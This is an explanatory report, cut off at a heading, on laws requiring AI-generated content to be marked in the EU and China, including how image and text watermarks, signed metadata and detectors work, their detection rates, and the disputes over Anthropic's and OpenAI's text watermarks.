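# Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked: the EU, China and US states

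## How labels, signed metadata and watermarks work

People often cannot tell AI-generated text, images, audio and video from human writing or real photographs and recordings. This makes it easy to impersonate someone, fake a news photograph or fill a forum with invented opinions. The European Union's AI Act lists misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception among the risks. Lawmakers have responded by requiring a mark on or in the content to show that an AI system made it.

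China acted first, with rules on "deep synthesis" in 2023 and more detailed labelling measures in 2025. The EU's marking duty began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote it on 30 September.

### Three kinds of mark

Suppose someone posts an AI-made picture of a flooded town square during a storm. The picture could carry a visible label, signed metadata, a watermark, or all three.

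A visible label is a notice that people can see without special software, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of an image. It holds little information, and anyone can crop it out.

Signed metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard for it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. The image generator records that an AI system made the picture, along with any later edits, and adds a cryptographic signature. If anyone then alters the record or the picture, the signature no longer matches. Older formats such as Exif, which cameras use, are unsigned, so anyone can rewrite them unnoticed. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nothing has changed since. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that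 it does not prove the content is true, and the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

A watermark is part of the image itself. An encoder stores a short string of bits by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder reads the bits. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, on the images their models make, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

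| | Visible label | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | That AI made the picture | Origin, signer and edit history | Usually a short identifier |
| Who can read it | Anyone who looks | Anyone with C2PA software | Whoever has the detector, often only the provider |
| After a screenshot | Survives if inside the frame | Lost | Often survives |
| After re-encoding | Survives | Lost or invalid | Often survives |
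| After upload to a platform | Survives if part of the picture | Often lost | Often survives |

Signed metadata does badly in this table because the signature covers the exact bytes of the file. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, note that resizing or a platform's upload process is enough to strip or invalidate the record. A picture without C2PA data may be a genuine photograph or an AI image saved as a screenshot.

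Signed metadata and watermarks work better together. A watermark has no room for an edit history, but it can carry an identifier that points to a copy of the signed record in an online repository. A checker can then recover the record after the file has lost it. Young and colleagues consider this pairing the most promising way to get results that the public can rely on. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the EU's code of practice calls for providers to use both marks. IPTC also says that fact-checkers currently have to upload a suspicious image to each AI company's checking tool in turn.

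Watermark detectors also make errors. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested TrustMark, an openly available image watermark, and its detector reported a mark on 5.9 to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They advise checkers to look for the specific identifier they expect, because accepting any readable message produces too many false positives.

### How a text watermark works

Plain text is harder to mark than a picture. C2PA data can travel inside a PDF or an Office document, but a paragraph pasted from a chat window into an email has no file to hold the record, so any mark has to be in the choice of words. Most image watermarks alter a finished picture, whereas the text watermarks now in use are added while the model is writing.

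A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are roughly 150 English words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and a sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" but will almost certainly not be "sugary". Ordinarily the program uses a random number to choose between the two likely words.

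Watermarking software influences this draw. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens and runs them through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. The software uses that number to choose which tokens to favour at this step. Because the preceding words keep changing, it may favour "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, so the reader sees no pattern.

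The detector uses the same key to repeat the calculation and find which tokens the key favours at each position in a text. It then counts the positions where a favoured token appears. It does not need the language model. Text written without the key will contain favoured tokens only about as often as chance predicts.

Schemes differ in how they push the model towards the favoured tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that shifts the probabilities. At each step, the software puts a share of the vocabulary, such as half, on a "green list" and adds a constant δ to the model's raw scores for those tokens. This multiplies the odds of a green token against any token not on the list by e^δ. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens and only one is green, the green token's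 chance rises from 50% to 88%. If the model was already 99.9% sure of a token that is not green, that token still has a chance of about 99.3%. The watermark therefore acts mostly where the model had several likely options, but it does change what the model tends to write.

A second family of schemes, dating from a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of randomness. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but someone who knows which digits they used can recognise the game afterwards. The drawback is that repeated answers to the same prompt come out more alike.

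SynthID-Text belongs to this second family in its standard configuration. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The key and the last four tokens determine each candidate's score, 0 or 1, for each round. In each match, the candidate with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token. The detector averages these scores over the whole text, and the average should be above one half for marked text.

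With two entrants per match, the rigged tournament leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Suppose a token has probability p. Both entrants are that token with probability p², and then it always wins. Exactly one entrant is that token with probability 2p(1 − p), and then it wins half the time on average. Its total probability of winning is p² + p(1 − p) = p. With more than two entrants, the probabilities change. The software can also run in this "distortionary" setting, which gives a stronger signal but somewhat worse text.

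Google tested the standard version on live traffic in its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared user ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and both differences could be due to chance. This is good evidence that users did not notice a drop in quality, though a thumbs-up is a crude measure. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) also points out that Google ran the trial itself and published only totals. The trial did not measure how well the detector works.

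### A worked example of detection

Assume, for simplicity, that the key favours half of all tokens at every step. In an unmarked text of T tokens, chance alone gives about T/2 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). The detector takes the actual count G and computes how many standard deviations it lies above that expectation:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A passage of 200 tokens with 120 favoured ones has z = (120 − 100)/√50 ≈ 2.8, a score that unmarked text reaches about 0.2% of the time. A passage of 25 tokens with 15 favoured ones has the same share, 60%, but its z is only 1, which unmarked text reaches about 16% of the time. If someone edits the longer passage until 110 of its 200 tokens are favoured, its z falls to about 1.4, which unmarked text reaches about 8% of the time.

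Length matters so much because z grows with the square root of T. At a 60% share, a text needs 400 tokens to reach z = 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. At 55%, the share left after the editing, the excess over 50% is half as large, so the text needs four times as many tokens, or 1,600.

Predictable text is also hard to watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so the key cannot influence the choice. Code and short factual answers contain many such predictable words, so their share of favoured tokens stays close to the one half expected without a watermark, regardless of length.

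The formula is an approximation and is less accurate for short texts. For 15 out of 25, an exact calculation gives 21%, not 16%. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of test flags more unmarked text in practice than the formula predicts. Repetition can also cause false positives. If the key favours "Obama" after "Barack", a human-written article about him could contain dozens of favoured tokens, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

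Measured detection rates vary widely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of their marked 200-token passages at z = 4, a threshold that unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its standard configuration, on two openly available models. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, they detected 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56 to 59% at 400. On code, the detector did barely better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because SynthID-Text leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, which makes the watermark harder to detect. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 experiment also used an older model continuing news articles. Newer models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for any watermark. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest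 scoring method, and a trained detector might do better.

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million human-written texts. If the pool also included 10,000 marked texts of 200 tokens each, a detector that catches 39% of them would correctly flag 3,900. Nearly three quarters of all the flagged texts would then be human work. Raising the threshold to z = 4 cuts the expected false alarms to about 30, but the detector then misses more marked text. Google's released detector returns "uncertain" for scores that fall between two thresholds.

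### Removal and forgery

Light editing usually leaves enough favoured tokens for a detector to find the watermark, at least in a long text, but a complete rewrite removes too many. It is an open question whether any watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it without completely rewriting the text.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly damaging the quality of the output. The paper proves that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a long series of such changes can lead to practically any other good answer. The attacker needs neither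 the watermark's key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

The argument depends on the detector having a low false-positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unwatermarked text can flag only a small fraction of all good answers, so an attacker who moves at random from one good answer to another for long enough will almost certainly end up outside that fraction. The new text can differ in meaning from the original. For a student's essay, any other essay that would earn the same grade is enough.

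The theorem doesn't show how hard it is to remove a watermark in practice, because the number of steps depends on how quickly the random changes carry a text away from its starting point, and the proof assumes that speed. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both of the theorem's assumptions. After hundreds of edits, a language model could still match every text to its original, and the best automated judge of quality reached an accuracy score of only 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and about 10% of the time once human reviewers had excluded the texts whose quality had dropped.

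These results suggest that removing watermarks is considerably harder than the theorem implies, but that may change. The attacks ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. Their proof also does not rule out weaker watermarks that survive copying and modest edits, which can still help keep AI text out of training data, trace exact copies, or make cheating less convenient. Someone who wants unmarked text may not need to remove a watermark at all, since it is hard to enforce watermarking on open models that people run on their own computers.

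Watermarks can also be forged. Someone who learns to imitate a provider's watermark can put it on text that the provider's model did not generate. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) gives the example of a person who spreads antisemitic material under a company's mark to discredit the company. With images, Young and colleagues worry about "reversal" attacks, which make a genuine photograph look synthetic so that viewers dismiss it. They also warn that attackers can practise on a detector that is open to everyone, which is a problem for any law meant to let the public check content.

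### Watermark detectors and style-based detectors

Many people know AI detection from a different kind of tool, such as the commercial service Pangram, that doesn't use a key. These tools estimate whether a machine wrote a text by looking for habits of phrasing, or for wording that a language model can predict unusually well. They can be tried on text from any model without the provider's help, but their accuracy depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing, and that difference may shrink as models improve. OpenAI withdrew its own tool of this type in 2023 because of low accuracy. Researchers have found that several such detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than others, apparently because a smaller vocabulary makes text more predictable.

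Those findings do not apply directly to watermark detectors, because a watermark detector tests for one key, not for style. A positive result means that a particular provider's model probably wrote some or all of the text, or heavily edited a person's draft. A negative result is consistent with a human author, another company's model, or a passage too short to test. Without the key, it is hard to establish even whether a watermark is present. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited a commercial model from outside and could not determine whether its text carried one.

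## The EU AI Act: Article 50 and the dispute over text watermarks

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a generative AI system to put a machine-readable mark on its output. Article 50(4) requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally, to tell the audience about deepfakes and some kinds of AI-written text. A newspaper that publishes a deepfake can't meet this second duty by relying on a watermark its software supplier embedded, because readers can't see the watermark.

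### What the law covers

Article 50(2) applies to images, audio, video and text. The provider must also make the output detectable, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. A solution is reliable if it distinguishes the provider's AI content from other content in normal conditions, and robust if it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Interoperable solutions allow detection across different providers' systems. A technique is feasible if it already exists and the field accepts it as good practice, so providers need not adopt experimental methods, though they must upgrade as the technology improves. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the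 EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented flood would therefore normally need a visible label if a company posted it as news. A private person who posts the same picture for non-professional reasons doesn't have to label it, and neither does a platform that only hosts it. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve providers' marks, but uploading often strips metadata, so the lack of a duty on platforms leaves a sizeable gap.

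AI-generated text needs a visible label only when someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The label is not needed if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, and a spell-check is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.

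The Guidelines lead to roughly these results:

| Output | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake video of a politician's speech | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfake in an obvious satire | Yes | Yes, but it need not spoil the work |
| AI-written news article that nobody reviewed | Yes | Yes |
| The same article after proper editorial review | Yes | No |
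| AI-written fantasy novel | Yes | No |
| Spelling and grammar corrections | No | No |
| Translation of a human-written text | No | Possibly, if it concerns a public matter and nobody reviewed it |
| Source code | No | No |

The Guidelines exclude source code, and the exclusion can cover comments that form an integral part of it. Nemecek and colleagues, however, write that source code falls under the same detectability duty as other output. The law firm William Fry warns that the exclusion may not be absolute. That caution is still useful for separate documentation or a chatbot's explanation of a program, which would count as ordinary text.

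The Guidelines also list AI translations among the minor alterations that need no mark, while summaries do need one. This is a generous reading of the Act, and a court could disagree with it. The Act exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, and a translation keeps the meaning but replaces every word.

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus created a grace period for marking, which ran to 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The grace period covered most of the chatbots and image generators that people used that summer. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

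### The Code of Practice

The Act does not name a particular technique or set a minimum detection rate. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives more detail. According to the code, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments.

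Signatory providers commit to using two layers of marking where one is not enough, such as signed metadata and a watermark on an image. They also commit to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, to provide free detectors, and to make detection interoperable by 2 February 2027.

Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. The Commission says that enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law forum, predicted that official approval would create a presumption of compliance. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed the Code as adequate. Companies that don't sign can use other methods but have to justify them on their own.

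About 190 organisations had signed by the start of August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 266 had signed by 18 November. Only 103 of the 266 had signed the section for providers, so most signatories have made commitments about visible labels but not about watermarks.

The law seems to have pushed companies beyond what they were doing voluntarily. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. Companies have since released detection tools, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested tools from thirteen companies in August 2026 and concluded that they needed improvement.

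### The watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT

Marking text has caused far more argument than marking images. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chosen not to release it, partly for commercial reasons. Willison (2024) quotes press reports of a 2023 survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. A rule for every provider in the EU market weakens that reason. It does not address another concern in the same survey, in which 69% of users expected cheating detection to produce false accusations.

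Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. The company applies it worldwide, saying it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. Users cannot turn it off. By early December, Anthropic had extended it to many older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of these, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the word choices are. Developers routinely change these settings, so some unmarked text will come from people who never tried to avoid the mark.

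The announcement set off a protest. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of cancelled subscriptions. On the code-sharing site GitHub, more than ten thousand users starred, or bookmarked, a tool within a week because its maker said it could remove the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some users complained that the mark was useless because anyone could remove it, while others complained that it was impossible to avoid.

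A better-founded complaint was that Anthropic marks text the law exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers' own releases could carry an AI signature even if they used Claude only to tidy or translate them. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, contrasted this with a fully AI-written article that can appear unlabelled. However, such an article escapes only the visible label, and the AI provider must still mark it. Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves few words for the watermark to act on, often too few to detect. This does not apply to translations, where Claude chooses every word.

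OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October it announced a watermark called textGrain for eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU. Customers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can switch the watermark on for select models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. This fits the structure of the Act, under which a company that sells a chatbot under its own name is itself a provider, even if the underlying model is OpenAI's. The Guidelines let that company rely on the model maker's mark but leave it responsible for compliance. The risk is that small companies will not know they have to switch the watermark on.

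OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company's test results support this. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. The most damaging result is the drop to 17% after a quarter of the words changed, because an ordinary careful edit might change that many.

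These rates look much better than the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at 200 tokens, but the two tests used different models, texts and detectors. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for the comparison.

Even an 80% detection rate is of limited use when marked text is rare. In the earlier example of a million human-written texts and 10,000 marked ones, OpenAI's detector would catch about 8,000 of the marked texts, but more than half of the texts it flagged would be human-written. If light editing cut the detection rate to 17%, about 85% of the flagged texts would be human-written.

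### Who can use the detectors

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the public check text for its watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, as well as some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Both companies do offer public tools for checking files. Anthropic's reads signed metadata, and OpenAI's covers images and audio.

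This is hard to reconcile with the Guidelines. According to the European Commission, marking alone does not satisfy Article 50(2), and a provider must also make the means of detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. Someone who receives a suspicious letter is exposed to it but cannot use either company's text detector. The Guidelines let providers use their own watermark detectors until a common standard exists, but that allowance doesn't mention limiting access to experts.

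Anthropic says its list of eligible organisations is consistent with its commitments under the Code. If so, the Code requires less than the Guidelines do, and a signatory probably has a good defence, since the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate. Restricting access also makes it harder for attackers to test attacks against the detector, but the mark is of little use to readers who cannot run the test. On the day the grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who first proposed this kind of watermark, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

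### Whether the watermark makes the text worse

The loudest objection in August was that watermarking would degrade Claude's writing, and especially its code. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has not released paired outputs with and without the watermark for outsiders to compare.

Nemecek and colleagues ran the closest available test in September 2026. They reused the set-up from their detection test, running SynthID-Text on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with the watermark, once without it using the same random seed, and once without it using a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers shows how much ordinary answers differ by chance. The researchers also decided in advance how large a difference they would treat as negligible.

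They found no measurable loss of quality in prose. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable another model finds the text, changed by 0.3% on both models, within the 5% limit. Changing the seed on Llama had a larger effect, 1.5%. In a blind comparison, a language model rated most pairs as ties, and the watermarked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1% on one model and 51.5% on the other.

The researchers tested code generation on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unwatermarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8%. The paper describes the loss as at most three points, but it could be somewhat larger, because the confidence interval runs just past five points, the limit the researchers had set.

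Any loss is surprising, because the experiment used the standard version of SynthID-Text, which leaves word probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys. A single key could still happen to work badly on a particular set of problems. Repeating the experiment with many keys would help show whether this explains the loss.

Their detector did so poorly on code partly because the watermark had little room to change many of the programs. Between 25% and 31% were identical, character for character, with and without it, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. The researchers treat the poor detection as a failure to meet providers' obligations, but that criticism loses most of its legal force if the Guidelines are right to exclude source code.

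The experiment covers only English prompts and small models, so it cannot settle how Claude behaves. But its results make it hard to argue that watermarking inevitably ruins text. Critics who still believe that Claude's output has worsened would need evidence from Claude itself, which only Anthropic can readily supply.

### Whether the law came too early

The strongest argument against the mandate is that nobody outside the companies can check how well the required mark works. OpenAI's own figures show that text watermarks are weak after editing. Benchmarks differ in the text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates they use, so a provider can report a good result on one and fail another. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no accredited body exists to audit the systems. The provider chooses the threshold, runs the detector and controls who may use it. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking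 Its Own Words* notes that only the holder of the secret key can run the test, so nobody can independently confirm a result.

The limits of watermark detection matter most to people accused of passing off AI text as their own. If a student writes an essay and asks Claude to polish it, a detector may correctly find a watermark but give the misleading impression that Claude wrote the essay. If the result is a false positive, the student can challenge it only through the company whose detector produced it. Article 50 does not govern how schools or employers use detection results.

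Mike Masnick goes further in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), arguing that the law addresses a threat that never really materialised and that it mainly burdens people who use AI properly. The second claim is somewhat persuasive for text, because someone who wants to deceive can paraphrase the output or use an unmarked model, while an honest user will usually leave the mark in place. It is less persuasive for images, where watermarks often survive screenshots and uploads.

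Lawmakers answer this objection mainly with the feasibility clause. Article 50(2) does not require a watermark that survives everything, so the proof that no watermark can resist every capable attacker does not make the law impossible to obey. But the clause also makes compliance hard to measure. A provider whose detector misses most edited text can say that nobody could do better, and without a shared test a regulator will struggle to prove otherwise.

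Layered marking works well for images but poorly for pasted text, which carries no metadata. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, which is reasonable for a legal document but slow for this technology. Within four months of the Code's publication, two of the largest providers had announced text watermarks that differed in method, coverage and rules of access.

Users also feared that the watermark could identify them. SynthID-Text as published carries no information about the user, and Anthropic says that nobody can trace its mark to a person or organisation. But a company could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by finding which key detects its watermark. The Guidelines rule out using information about the content's creator for marking and detection, which gives users a legal argument against this practice. Outsiders still cannot see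 how a company assigns its keys.

The objection about verification is therefore stronger than the objections about quality or technical impossibility, though part of it would be easy to address. Nemecek and colleagues propose that providers release matched outputs with and without the watermark, offer a detector that reports a score, and disclose their settings, including any threshold for leaving predictable text unmarked. A provider could do all of this alone. Their other proposals, for accredited audits, a common test protocol and a shared detection interface, need institutions or cooperation between companies. Of these, the Code's deadline of 2 February 2027 covers only the shared interface. Article 50(7) allows the Commission to impose binding common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, but in July the Commission found it adequate.

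## China: the 2023 deep synthesis rules and the 2025 labelling measures

China's marking requirements are less technically demanding than the EU's. Companies must add a visible label and a short metadata record, both of which they can already produce, while watermarks are optional. Platforms have more duties than under the EU rules, since they must check uploads for the metadata and show viewers a notice. Metadata is easy to remove, which is the main weakness of this approach.

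### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" covers the use of generative algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, so it includes chatbot answers and digitally restored photographs as well as deepfakes such as face swaps and cloned voices.

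Article 16 requires providers to mark whatever their users generate or edit, without interfering with its use, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, voice cloning, face generation and swapping, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that significantly alters content. Providers of other services only have to give users a way to add a label.

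The Provisions set no wording, size or position for the visible label and no format for the hidden mark, so a company could comply with a mark that no other company could read. They also set no rules for how platforms should handle marked files. In August 2023 a standards committee proposed some of the missing details in a draft guide, with three days for public comment. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the draft called for a notice such as "AI-Generated" that covered at least 0.3% of the screen or was at least 20 pixels high.

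### Labels and metadata under the 2025 rules

The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* filled most of these gaps. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 中央网信办) issued them with three other agencies in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The Measures set out each party's duties, and the standard specifies the label formats.

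AI services must add a visible label in the situations that Article 17 of the older Provisions covers, and any file a user downloads must normally contain it. The standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, gives these formats:

| Medium | Label | Position and size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a small "AI" corner mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
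| Image | Words such as "AI-generated" | Edge or corner; height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short) | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | Words such as "AI-generated" | Edge or corner of the opening picture, for at least 2 seconds; height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Virtual scene | Words such as "AI-generated" | Edge or corner of the opening view; height at least 5% of the shortest side |
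| Chat window | Words such as "AI-generated" | Always on display, near the content or elsewhere in the window |

The video rule is weak, because anyone who trims the first two seconds may also remove the label.

The hidden mark is a line of text in the file's metadata under the name "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It has seven fields. The first gives the content's status, which is 1 if it is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if someone suspects it is. Two fields give the AI service's identity and its reference number for the item, and two more do the same for the platform. The last two are reserve fields where the AI service and the platform can store security data, such as a digital signature. These are optional, so many records may lack the protection against tampering that C2PA's signed metadata has.

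If someone asks Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, for a 1080 by 1920 pixel video of a flooded town square, the text of the AI label in the corner must be at least 54 pixels high. Doubao also writes a metadata record with status 1, its own name or code, and a number for the video. No platform has handled the file yet, so the platform fields repeat Doubao's details.

The user then uploads the video to Bilibili, a video platform. Bilibili reads the record, displays a notice that the video is AI-generated, and replaces the platform details with its own. If someone later reposts the file on Weibo, Weibo's details replace Bilibili's. The file then shows which service made the video and which platform last carried it, but not any platforms in between.

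### How a platform chooses its notice

The Measures give platforms three possible notices, depending on the evidence:

| Evidence | Notice to viewers | Status in metadata |
|---|---|---|
| The file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects AI generation | 3 |

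If the flood video loses its metadata on the way to Bilibili and the user doesn't declare that it is AI-generated, Bilibili has to notice the words in the corner or find other signs of AI. Even then, it will tell viewers only that it suspects the video is AI-generated. The wording of the notice for declared content is also oddly cautious, since few people have a reason to claim falsely that they used AI.

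Relying on metadata also makes forgery possible. Someone could copy an unprotected AIGC record into a genuine video and cause a platform to tell viewers, without qualification, that the video is AI-generated.

Users must declare AI content when they post it. In May 2026 the CAC made a declaration compulsory for every short video, including those made without AI. Users must choose one of six tags: fictional or staged content, AI-generated content, marketing, a repost, personal opinion, or "no label needed". The last is meant for recordings of real life and isn't shown to viewers. About a month later, the state broadcaster CCTV tested twelve platforms. 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) reports that ten required a choice, while JD and Baidu's publishing service let the reporter post without one. The test checked only whether the menu appeared, and a dishonest user can still pick "no label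 needed".

### App stores, removal and unlabelled output

App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling documents. This gives regulators some leverage over small developers, who need the stores to reach customers.

The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. They set no penalties of their own. Regulators punish breaches under other laws, so there is no single maximum fine like the AI Act's.

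A user who doesn't want a visible label, such as a film-maker, can legally ask the AI service to leave it off. The service must first explain in its user agreement that the user becomes responsible for labelling, and must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the file should still carry the metadata record.

### Why China chose metadata over watermarks

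In a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explained why the Measures only encourage watermarks. He accepts that watermarks are more robust, but says they are complex and that China's many small and medium-sized platforms lack the technical capacity to handle them. The metadata keeps only the last platform's details because a full history would take more storage and processing. Platforms don't have to run AI detection either, because their ability to recognise AI content varies. Yu calls user declarations combined with platforms' own checks a low-cost alternative.

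This is a reasonable response to immature technology, and it makes compliance easier to check than in the EU, because an inspector can open a file and see whether the AIGC record is there, without a secret key or a dispute over detection thresholds. But the record is as easy to lose as other metadata, and pasted text, for which the EU's code of practice calls for a watermark, cannot carry the record. Once the metadata is gone, the system depends on the user's honesty or on detection that the law does not require.

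A newspaper test shows how cheaply someone can exploit this. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026), a report for *Southern Metropolis Daily*, describes how reporters posted AI-made pictures of handmade jewellery on several platforms without declaring that they were AI-generated. Every platform labelled the pictures within ten minutes. The reporters then ran them through label-removal tools, including two from a second-hand marketplace where most such tools cost between 1 and 10 yuan, less than two US dollars. When they uploaded the pictures again, the labels no longer appeared, even on a picture that had carried a visible AI mark. The fictitious jewellery shop attracted followers, and someone asked how to buy the earrings.

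Experts told the newspaper that the tools rewrite metadata and add noise to the pixels. They said platforms' first checks rely mainly on metadata, because examining the pixels of every upload would be expensive and slow. One of them, Zheng Jianpeng of a compliance company, said a true watermark would survive this treatment. If he is right, requiring watermarks and requiring platforms to look for them would have defeated these tools. The test was small, so it shows that evasion is possible but not how common it is.

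Yu lists watermarking, detection and recognition of hidden labels across platforms as areas for further work, so the current arrangement may be a first stage.

### Enforcement and the share of content with labels

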